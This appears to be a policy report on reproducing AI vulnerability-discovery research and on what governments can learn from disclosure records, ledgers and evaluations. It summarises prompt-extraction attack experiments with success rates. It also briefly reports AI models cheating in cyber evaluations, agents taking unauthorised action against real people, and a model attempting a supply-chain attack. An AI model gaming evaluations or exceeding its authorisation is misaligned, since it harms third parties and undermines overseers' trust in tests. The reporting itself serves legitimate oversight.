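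*ChatGPT, is this real?* (Vansteenhuyse, April 2026) compares the AI policies of NDSS, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS, and finds USENIX Security's the most lax. NDSS introduced its rules for 2025, and the other three followed for 2026. Vansteenhuyse also writes that only IEEE S&P requires authors to disclose help with grammar, but ACM CCS requires a line in the acknowledgements even for that. He compiled the comparison by hand, so he may have misread the CCS rule, or CCS may have changed it.

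IEEE S&P has changed its rule since his comparison. Its previous call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, required authors to include a section on their use of language models at the end of the paper. If a model was integral to the method, they had to describe its use in detail and explain how they had dealt with the resulting limitations, such as the difficulty of reproducing results from a closed model. Of the four rules, this one connects disclosure to reproducibility most directly.

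For 2027, the AI statement goes into a field on the submission form. The organisers tell researchers with accepted papers to copy their ethics statement from the form into the final version, but give no matching instruction for the AI field, so it isn't clear that readers will ever see it. A statement that only reviewers can read might help them judge the paper, but it wouldn't help another team repeat the work.

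Vansteenhuyse's own paper has one of the fuller disclosures. He used AI for much of the research and writing and explains what each model did. GPT-5.2 proposed eight research questions, three of which he kept, and wrote analysis code and most of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected the code, and Gemini 3 edited the draft and acted as a reviewer. He wrote the discussion himself and printed his prompts in an appendix. However, the disclosure omits the models' exact versions and the dates he used them.

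### Sharing the code and data

Rules on artifacts, meaning the code, data and scripts behind a paper, may do more for reproducibility than disclosure statements. With the artifacts, another team can run the agent itself instead of relying on a statement that "an agent searched the code".

USENIX Security has the weakest disclosure rule of the four and one of the strictest artifact rules. Every 2027 submission must include an "Open Science" appendix that lists the artifacts or explains why the authors can't provide them. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* makes acceptance conditional on authors sharing any artifacts they can make public, and an accepted paper will be rejected if they don't. The organisers allow exceptions for licensing restrictions, harm to study subjects and the risk of helping attackers.

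CCS also requires an appendix of this kind, and its reviewers may reject a paper if they cannot evaluate a central claim without a missing artifact. IEEE S&P and NDSS strongly encourage sharing but don't require it. Once IEEE S&P accepts a paper, its authors can apply for badges showing that their artifact is permanently available, that it works, and that evaluators could reproduce the main results with it. For the last badge, evaluators accept results within a tolerance and, for lengthy experiments, a smaller version. These allowances make sense for AI agents, which can be expensive to run and may never give exactly the same result twice.

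USENIX Security's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "No Replication submissions" among its main changes for 2027. Researchers who repeat another team's AI bug hunt will therefore have one fewer major conference where they can publish the results. The same document points authors to Hallucinator, an open-source checking tool that the organisers will also use on submissions. Fabricated content is a real problem, but a paper without it can still omit details another team needs to reproduce the work.

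Shared artifacts don't always work. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), a replication study of an AI flaw detector, cites an analysis of 85 language-model studies from 2024, in which only 5 of the 18 that provided artifacts had complete, executable ones. The reasons included missing scripts, unspecified software versions and retired models.

### How often papers identify the model

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of whether papers identify their models. It covers 72 papers about language models from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper for nine common problems.

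The most common problem was that readers couldn't tell exactly which model the researchers had used. This affected 53 papers (73.6%) entirely and another nine partly. None of these papers mentioned it as a limitation.

The test was strict, since a paper failed if it didn't identify the model's snapshot (a fixed version released on a specific date), even if it gave a name such as "GPT-4", which can refer to several snapshots. Only 15 of the 72 papers were about detecting vulnerabilities, and all of them are at least two years old. The 73.6% is therefore evidence that the habit was widespread in 2023 and 2024, but it is not an estimate for today's papers on AI bug hunting. A newer survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), lists weak reporting of the steps agents take among the field's recurring gaps, which gives some reason to think that reporting is still poor.

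Evertz and colleagues then tested whether the missing details change results. They repeated an experiment in detecting hateful posts from a paper that had specified its model only as "GPT-4". One version caught 82% of the hateful posts, another 41% and a third 62%. This probably exaggerates the effect of a quiet update, because the second version is GPT-4 Turbo and the third is GPT-4.1. Still, someone trying to repeat the original experiment could have picked the wrong one.

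In their second experiment, a cleaner comparison, they gave models a secret key with instructions to protect it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. The rates for two snapshots of GPT-4 differed much less, at 9.6% and 8.1%.

Attack results on downloadable models also depend on how the model was compressed. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example with 2 or 8 bits each. Attacks on CodeLlama 7b from the distributor Ollama succeeded 18% of the time on the uncompressed model and 70% of the time on the 2-bit version. At 8 bits, the rate was 14% for Ollama's copy but 63% for a copy from another distributor, TheBloke. Heavy compression did not always make a model easier to attack, as Ollama's 2-bit Llama 2 leaked its secret less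 often than the full model.

These experiments show that two teams can report using the same model and get very different results. None of the experiments involved searching software for flaws, so they can't show how many bugs a different snapshot would find.

### Identical searches with different results

Naming the exact model is not enough either, because a language model's output usually varies somewhat at random. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tested this by running a flaw scanner ten times on identical input. Each run started with the same 30,594 candidate locations, and a model-based agent then judged which were likely to be bugs.

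The ten runs each produced between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 different locations they listed appeared in all ten lists. A paper that gave only the total from one run would look easy to reproduce, even though another team's list could be quite different.

Models may report well-known flaws more consistently than new ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the reference vulnerabilities that models found appeared in all five repeated scans. Of the models' other reports, only 14% appeared in every scan and about half appeared just once. These other reports were not necessarily wrong, because the reference list came from a scanner made by Snyk, the company behind the study. The inconsistency is worrying for papers on new discoveries, since a previously unknown flaw is likely to be among the reports that are harder to reproduce.

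Variation between runs can reverse a conclusion. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared several harnesses and ran every test twice. In the main comparison, one change to the harness appeared to hurt GPT-5.5 in the first run (−17) and help it in the second (+5). A paper based on either run alone could have recommended the wrong harness. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave fully consistent results across three attempts, although Gemini came close.

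Some systems give more consistent results. *AgentLens* (2026), a tool for auditing AI agents, confirmed 7 or 8 vulnerabilities in each of five runs on the coding assistant Aider. The researchers kept its map of the program fixed and let the model vary only the attacks and test scenarios. Keeping part of the process constant probably helps, though runs with similar counts may have found different flaws.

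Technical failures can look like differences between models. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same target. Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. If the paper had left this out, readers might have blamed the model. The researchers reported these runs separately and released all 400 logs.

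### What another team would need to know

Suppose a paper reports that an AI agent found 12 previously unknown flaws in image libraries. The table, which uses invented details, shows what the researchers would have to state for another team to repeat the search. The first row follows Evertz and colleagues' advice on identifying a hosted model. Several of the other items are also needed to calculate a success rate.

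| Item | What the paper could state | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The full dated name, the settings, and access through the maker's programming interface from 3 to 14 March | The same product name may later refer to a different model |
| Prompts | The complete text, including standing instructions and any changes during the study | A hint about where to look could explain a discovery |
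| Harness | The code at a fixed version, with the tools the agent could use | A different harness may find different flaws |
| Budget | At most $40 and three hours per run, $8,000 in total | A shorter search might fail simply because it stopped too soon |
| Number of runs | Five per library, with the number of runs that found each flaw and any that crashed | One run may miss flaws that five would find |
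| Targets tried | All 40 libraries and their exact versions, including 31 with no confirmed flaws | The successes alone make the agent look too reliable |
| Rejected candidates | 150 reports, of which people rejected 120 as false and 18 as duplicates or ordinary bugs | The team must plan for the checking as well as the search |
| Human intervention | Two people chose the libraries, restarted six stalled runs and checked the reports for 90 hours, but gave no hints | Expert help could be part of the method |

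The number of runs that found each flaw is especially useful, because it helps to show whether a second team's result really conflicts with the first. If a single run has a chance *r* of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a flaw turned up in one of the original five runs, a rough estimate of *r*, the chance of finding it in a single run, is 0.2. A second team that copied everything perfectly and also made five runs would still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). If the flaw turned up in four of the original five runs, the second team would find it over 99% of the time.

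Suppose six of the 12 flaws were of the first kind and six of the second. A team that ran the agent only once on each library should expect to find about six (6 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8). Finding six would be a successful repeat, though a reader who knew only the total of 12 might think it had failed. Six may be slightly optimistic, since the paper would list only flaws that turned up at least once, some of which were lucky finds.

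In *The History Is the Detector*, a typical run produced 55% of the findings from all ten runs, three runs together produced 76%, and five produced 86%. These percentages will differ for other systems, but they suggest that a paper based on one run is hard to test fairly. Researchers who can do only one run should say so.

### When other researchers cannot use the model

Researchers can't reproduce a result without access to the model, even if the paper reports its methods completely. For instance, most researchers could not have repeated Anthropic's early vulnerability searches with Claude Mythos Preview. Companies also retire models, sometimes before other researchers have checked a paper's results.

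If a newer model is used instead, its training data may include information about flaws that have since become public. A model that "finds" such a flaw again may only be reproducing the advisory. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test examples to a small model's training data, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of flaws found and runs from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. They found no sign that the commercial models they tested had memorised a well-known set of vulnerabilities, but they still recommend testing on data from after a model's training ended.

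Rerunning the reproducers is the simplest partial answer and doesn't require the original model. This confirms the 12 flaws but doesn't show that an agent found them or could find them again.

AI-generated reproducers need careful checking because they often include their own test of whether the attack worked. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined published artifacts for validating vulnerabilities with AI. Of 18 artifacts from papers, 11 ran to completion, some after small repairs. In 58 of a separate set of 102 cases, the CVE identifier inside the script differed from the stated one.

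The built-in tests were worse, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45% in one evaluation, so they accepted 60% of real successes but also 55% of failures. An "exploit successful" message was therefore almost worthless as evidence. A team checking the image-library flaws should decide independently what counts as success, then run each reproducer on both the vulnerable and repaired versions.

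Full logs would help readers check the claim about the agent, although they can't show that it would succeed again. Researchers can also repeat part of the study with a model that others can use. *AgentLens* found 7 vulnerabilities in Aider with GLM-5.2, close to its average of 7.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. A similar result with a second model makes a paper less dependent on one company's product. If the second model did much worse, that would suggest the original findings depended mostly on the restricted model.

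### The risk of publishing attack methods

Some details that make a paper reproducible could also help attackers. This applies to harnesses as well as exploits, since a harness that finds flaws in image libraries can keep finding new ones after the first 12 are fixed. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* withholds some findings because one program it tested still had unfixed vulnerabilities.

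Giving sensitive files only to reviewers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that intruders had breached its submission system, HotCRP, and downloaded about 500 papers and attachments. Researchers should think hard before uploading a working exploit for an unfixed flaw there, even if the reviewers are trustworthy.

Delayed release works well for exploits. IEEE S&P's artifact evaluators can accept material that will stay private until an embargo ends. The conference normally requires authors to tell vendors about vulnerabilities before the end of the rebuttal period, when authors answer reviewers' questions. In the meantime, researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short code that changes if the files are altered. Readers could later use it to check that the released files are the ones the paper relied on.

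Delaying release doesn't help if a harness will remain dangerous. IEEE S&P does not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public, but USENIX Security asks authors to give reviewers such artifacts where possible and to mark them as private in the appendix. Other teams would still be unable to run the harness, so confidence in the results would depend partly on the reviewers' judgement.

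The risk of helping attackers is a weaker excuse for omitting the rest of the checklist, because an attacker gains very little from learning the model snapshot, the number of runs, the cost, or how many reports were false. Researchers can publish all of these immediately and add the names of vulnerable targets once fixes are available.

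## What governments could learn from disclosure

Governments have to act on AI and software flaws without waiting for researchers to reproduce one another's results. They must decide when to restrict a model and how much to spend on the people who fix and catalogue flaws, and they must estimate how soon attackers are likely to have the model's abilities. Labels on CVE records that disclose AI assistance would help a little with each of these, but other evidence is often better or arrives sooner.

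### When to restrict a model

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline because of security worries. The news site The Record reported that officials relaxed the order a few weeks later. They could not have learned much about the danger from CVE records. In April, VulnCheck had connected only one record to Project Glasswing, although Anthropic was already talking about thousands of flaws.

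Public records lag because finders keep a flaw private until it is fixed or a deadline passes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets that deadline at 90 days for anything the company reports before 2027. Officials may have much less time than that under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. If Anthropic used the model to find a flaw and reported it on the first of those days, the flaw could stay out of the public record until two months after the 30 days ended. From January 2027 Anthropic will aim for 30 days for critical and high-severity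 flaws and 45 days for the rest, so there will still be a delay, though a shorter one.

Disclosure labels are more useful once people are using a model. Officials deciding whether to lift a restriction on a model could check how many vulnerability records named it and how serious the flaws were. They would need the exact model name, not just a credit to "Claude".

The order bases the first decision on tests. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will struggle to judge an official claim that a model is dangerous or safe. Public labels would at least give them something to compare that claim with.

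### How much to spend on repairs

Stenberg's May essay about the pressure on curl, collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), contains the kind of figures a funder needs. The project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. Halfway through a release cycle, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. Stenberg wanted more of the companies that use curl to pay for its development so that he could share the work with more developers, but he did not expect this to happen.

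A maintainer needs the same number of hours to check a report whether or not AI was involved, so a funder who knows the hours and the backlog knows most of what matters. AI labels on CVE records would also leave out much of this work, because maintainers spend time on rejected reports, which never become records.

Knowing what share of vulnerability reports involved AI would help a funder forecast future reports. A rise due to a few enthusiastic researchers may fade, but one due to AI searches will probably continue as models get cheaper. The information would also help a government decide who should pay for repairs. If two companies' models produced half of a project's backlog, it could reasonably ask those companies to contribute.

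Maintainers' own statistics would be better evidence on these questions than the public record. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA issued in July with the NSA and agencies from three other countries, advises suppliers to review the number, quality and completeness of the outside reports they receive. A supplier that already keeps such figures could easily add the number of AI-assisted reports.

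The executive order's one provision on grants may make the imbalance worse. It directs the White House budget office to look for federal grant money for people developing advanced AI vulnerability *detection*. Yet by November, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of those reports were recent and others were probably wrong, so the figures are only a rough measure of the need for repair work, but they suggest that a government should consider funding repair before it pays for more discovery.

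The same reasoning applies to the CVE Program, which CISA funds. Its costs depend on how many records CNAs publish, how many disputes arise and how much checking the records need. The AI share could help predict those costs, but the program would have to process the records regardless of the share.

### Uplift needs a comparison

Many of the questions officials ask about AI and hacking are really about uplift. For vulnerability research, this is

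uplift = flaws people find with AI − flaws the same people would have found without it

Perfect labels could show how many flaws researchers found with AI, but not how many they would have missed without it. Suppose researchers label 300 flaws in a year as found with AI. The uplift is 20 if they would have found 280 of those by hand, and 250 if they would have found only 50, but the records would be identical in both cases.

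The cleanest way to get the second number is an experiment. A government could recruit researchers of similar experience, give a randomly chosen half of them access to a model, and give everyone the same programs to examine and the same number of hours. The difference between the two groups' results would estimate the uplift for researchers with that level of experience. The uplift might be quite different for beginners, whom officials may worry about more, so the experiment would need a group of beginners too. Mosk's study of firms with and without Mythos Preview approximates this comparison in real conditions, but without random assignment.

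Duplicate discoveries provide a little evidence about what people would have found without one company's model, but not about what they would have found without AI. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had evidently found these problems or fixed them by accident, so Claude's contribution to security in those cases was close to zero. But the other person may have used AI as well, as AISLE did when it reported an OpenSSL flaw two months before Anthropic's Alex Gaynor.

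When the same vulnerability is found twice, it would help governments if both discoveries were labeled to show whether the finder used AI, and which model. If most of the earlier finders had worked by hand, AI would mainly be speeding up discoveries that were coming anyway. If most had used a rival model, restricting a single company's product would achieve little.

### Attackers don't file reports

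Someone who plans to break into a hospital has no reason to report the flaw to the software's maintainer or fill in a credits field. Labels therefore describe defenders and researchers, apart from the rare attacker whose methods later become known. If AI-labelled discoveries doubled, a government could conclude that defenders were using AI more or better, but the labels wouldn't show whether attackers' discoveries had also doubled, grown tenfold or barely begun.

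CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is closer to what officials need because it lists flaws that attackers have used. The agency now lets researchers nominate flaws for the list through a form or by email, according to The Record. But evidence of an attack rarely shows how the attacker found the flaw or whether a model wrote the exploit. Many attackers also wait for someone else to publish a flaw, in which case AI may have helped them exploit it but not find it.

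Combining the catalogue with discovery labels would make it possible to compare AI-discovered flaws with similar ones that people found, a comparison missing from Securin's examples. It still wouldn't show how many unknown flaws attackers were holding.

Defenders and attackers also have different tools. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview first, so they should find vulnerabilities that most attackers can't yet find. How long that lead lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Both performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

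If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, downloadable models would have abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and November. But AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models.

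A label that names the model could help governments forecast attacks, most of all when anyone can download that model. If researchers began to credit serious discoveries to such a model, officials would know that attackers could use it too, and that no company could stop them by suspending an account. Officials couldn't learn this from a label that read only "AI-assisted".

### How Anthropic counts its findings

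AI developers know which flaws their models found, and can count findings that never become CVE records. Anthropic publishes the most detailed account, with a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. The table shows the stages a finding goes through as of 2 November 2026, using Anthropic's figures and the definitions in its *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Step | Findings | What the number includes |
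|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before any checking |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings that one of six security companies tried to reproduce and assess |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | Real bugs, including ones already reported and ones maintainers may not fix |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | Findings with a report written by the reviewing firm |
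| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings without the same independent check, some of them possibly false |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes that maintainers released after the report, whether or not users have installed them |

Anthropic also counts 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories). This total is not a count of flaws, because one finding can have both kinds of identifier, at least four findings on the public list have two CVE identifiers each, and some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory. On 2 November, only 95 of the 230 CVE records appeared on the public list, because Anthropic adds an identifier only after the disclosure period has ended and the CNA has published the record.

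The first number is the easiest to misuse, because a candidate is only a model's suspicion. Outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and judged 94.2% of those valid. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 31,590, since Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe. It also reflects the firms' judgement, not the maintainers'. Anthropic accepts that a firm can be wrong, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, although a slow one.

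More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report all the real bugs they know about. Governments could not learn of this backlog from CVE labels, and it may be the most valuable part of the account for them because it shows that flaws are being found faster than anyone can deal with them.

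#### The ledger's sealed entries

Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a finding, it can add a hash of the details to its public ledger without revealing the flaw. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the original document, which anyone can check against the hash.

The document contains the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, steps to reproduce it, and severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, so the hash stops Anthropic from quietly improving its account later. The hash is weaker evidence about dates, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a cautious reader would rely on the day an outsider first saw the hash.

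The document has no set place for the model's version, the cost of the search or the hours people put in. The dashboard combines Mythos Preview with other Claude models, so an official considering a restriction on one model would have to ask Anthropic for separate figures. The ledger has 7,349 entries, far fewer than the number of candidates, so most of the model's wrong guesses appear only in the first total.

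### Where the totals did not match

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has checked Anthropic's account twice. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), he found that 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers and that the ledger listed 27 as fixed. The ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, although the public list now includes it. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline. Garrity estimated that the company would need about 2.4 years to report the rest at its pace so far.

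By his second check, in September, the number of candidates had grown to 26,153, but only 2,736 (10.5%) were in the ledger. Of those, maintainers had fixed 202 and received another 2,096 that were not marked as fixed. Anthropic had withdrawn 245, had yet to report 191, and had marked 2 as duplicates.

Garrity calculated that 0.8% of the findings had been fixed. That figure is accurate but makes the programme look worse than it was, because the other 99.2% included thousands of unchecked guesses. He also doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were valid, since the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. Those numbers don't contradict each other, because a valid finding can wait months for a fix, and Anthropic may withdraw an entry only because editing its details changed its hash.

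His comparison of Anthropic's own totals is harder to dismiss:

| What Garrity compared | Dashboard or separate list | Main ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed findings | 421 | 202 |
| CVE identifiers | 70 | 82 |
| GitHub advisories | 49 | 77 |

Anthropic's rules may explain the first row. The company usually waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so it could have counted a fix on the dashboard before showing it in the ledger. The rules don't obviously explain the other two rows, where both numbers are for identifiers on the same public site. Garrity wondered whether AI had helped to produce the ledger and too few people had reviewed it. He had no direct evidence, but GCVE's label for AI-written records could answer this kind of question.

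Anthropic has since corrected some of its numbers. Three totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, were lower in November than in October. Anthropic explained that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had also stopped counting some it had withdrawn. It is a good sign that the company published the reason. But anyone who used the October totals as evidence would have overstated the number of distinct flaws, and no outsider could have known by how much.

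#### Severity according to Claude and to maintainers

Garrity also looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's critical or high ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5). The figure would be 56% only if Claude had also given one of those ratings to every finding that maintainers did.

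Maintainers aren't neutral judges, since a severe flaw in their software embarrasses them. But they know how people use the software, and Claude had to rate each flaw before any outside review. The comparison covers only findings that maintainers chose to rate, usually in a published advisory, so the gap could be larger or smaller for the rest. Garrity also points out that the ledger omits the detailed scores behind each rating, which would show where the two sides disagreed.

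An official who reads that a model found thousands of high-severity flaws should ask who rated their severity. Anthropic's dashboard lets readers filter the figures by the source of the rating.

### When five findings became one

The test of Mythos on curl shows how much a maintainer's verdict can differ from a model's report. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to the model but never received access, so someone who already had it ran the scan and sent him the report on 6 May. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities.

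curl's security team spent several hours on the five. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and the team found hardly any false alarms among those.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no sign that it found flaws much better than earlier tools. The test is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Earlier AI tools had already found many of the easier bugs in curl, which is also unusually well tested, and he acknowledged that Mythos might do better on other software. He also said that all modern AI models are now good at finding flaws, which gives governments reason for concern.

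One correct claim in five can be consistent with the firms' 94.2%, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if it falls outside what the project promises to protect against. curl's team asked whether each finding was a vulnerability in curl. A firm might well have accepted the ordinary bug, and perhaps some of the documented behaviour too. Most claims in the larger batch curl received from Anthropic's OSS Scanner in November also turned out to be ordinary bugs.

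Governments can measure new risk better with the maintainers' verdict than with the firms' figure, which is closer to a measure of whether the model understands code. Developers should report both, along with the number of findings that maintainers rejected.

### What the companies promise to disclose

Anthropic's disclosure policy commits it to labelling reports from AI-powered discovery, and to labelling proposed fixes by their origin. These labels inform the recipient, but the commitment doesn't cover the public record, where the CNA decides how to word the credit.

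The same policy says that every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports without the outside firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. This would be consistent with the policy only if Anthropic's own staff had checked many of the other reports that the outside firms had not.

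OpenAI published its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* earlier, in September 2025. Under the policy, a security engineer reviews each report from an automated system before it goes out, and a second engineer reviews each report that an engineer wrote. The company also aims to include steps to reproduce the flaw, but it does not promise to tell the recipient whether AI was involved.

OpenAI's rule on crediting vulnerabilities is confusing. The company will credit them to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", and Aardvark is the name of its AI security agent. But the policy covers flaws that employees find by hand as well as those that automated tools find, so an employee's own discovery could appear under the agent's name. OpenAI "may" credit particular people, systems or agents where this applies, but a precise credit is not guaranteed. Anyone counting Aardvark credits as AI discoveries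 could therefore count too many.

Both companies also sell the models whose abilities they describe, and both can change their policies at any time. A government that wanted to rely on their accounts should ask each company for the same figures: findings by model version, programs searched, reports rejected, and hours of human work. It would also need the right to check a random sample against the original logs, which could remain confidential.

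### Government tests and incident reports

Government evaluators can avoid several of these problems because they choose the tasks and count the failures. AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as analysing a program without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a website. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CVE labels could not be used to compare models this way, because nobody gives all the models the same tasks.

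AISI also estimates how fast the length of tasks that models can complete on their own has grown, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. In February it put the doubling time at 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since beaten the faster trend. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are already old, but officials can use the method to update the estimates within weeks of receiving a model.

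In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does similar work. NIST says that CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to evaluate models before and after public release. These evaluations suit decisions about release much better than CVE records do because they can happen before the model is public.

Tests have their own weaknesses. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact. It has found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and has shown that a model's measured ability changes when the model is allowed more computing power. Its simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine reported that AISI's researchers, after testing Mythos Preview, said they "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended systems.

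Discovery labels would supplement the tests, because they describe real software and the ways people use the models. If a model scored well but, after a year, hardly any records named it, officials could investigate whether the test was too easy, people were not disclosing its use, or maintainers had yet to fix what it found. They could also investigate if a surprisingly large number of records named a model with modest scores. Someone might have built a much better harness for it.

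Incident reports cover harm or near-harm outside the laboratory, which tests and labels do not. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that others rely on. Such incidents matter when deciding whether to restrict a model, but they would never appear in a vulnerability record because they concern the model's behaviour, not a flaw in a product.

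AISI knew that AI was responsible because AISI was running the agents. An ordinary victim usually sees only the damage, and would often have to answer "unknown" to a question about AI on an incident form. Investigators would need evidence from the attacker's computers or an AI company's logs to find out whether AI was involved.

### What officials have asked for so far

The US government has built a channel for AI-discovered flaws without requiring anyone to label them as such. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check them and help distribute fixes. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, launched in July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes participation as voluntary, with no mandatory reporting. The order gives the clearinghouse the job of coordinating patches, but it contains no details about how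 a report should travel or what it should contain. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, overstated this gap when it complained that the order did not address how machine-found vulnerabilities reach defenders.

CISA describes Gold Eagle as a way to receive, check and remove duplicates from "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". For traditional disclosure, it tells people to keep using VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination platform, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The choice of channel is therefore a rough label for AI use. Counting reports by channel would be a poor way to measure that use, however, because a person who used AI only to write the report could reasonably choose either one, and CISA has released little about how Gold Eagle sorts its reports. Cybersecurity Dive noted that most of the limited public information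 came from the executive order.

Other official documents also don't ask reporters to disclose AI use. The July guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that a report contain a minimised reproducer, a written explanation and an impact assessment. It also recommends that advisories credit the researcher, if the researcher agrees. The guidance never mentions AI. The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies requires evidence but no AI label.

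The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* comes closest to recording AI use. It has a box for "any specific tools or techniques used", where a reporter could name a model and describe the harness. But someone who had used AI only to write the report might leave it blank, and free-text answers are hard to count.

NIST's August request for comments on its vulnerability database also covered AI. Two of the questions quoted in Paubox's *NIST seeks public input on overhauling vulnerability database for AI era* concern how to make AI-driven decisions transparent and what part AI should play in automated repairs. Both are about AI that processes vulnerability information, not about how someone found the flaw. Derek B. Johnson of CyberScoop wrote that it was unclear how the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would interact with the database, so a label collected there might not reach the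 public record.

Finders do not have to disclose AI use under the executive order, the joint guidance or the CVE pilot. A small change could still give officials useful figures. The agencies behind Gold Eagle and VINCE could ask every reporter what first led them to the flaw and which model, if any, they used, then publish monthly totals of reports received, confirmed and fixed. The totals would not identify unfixed flaws or individual researchers, so people who report anonymously could answer too. They would also include the rejected reports that CVE records leave out.
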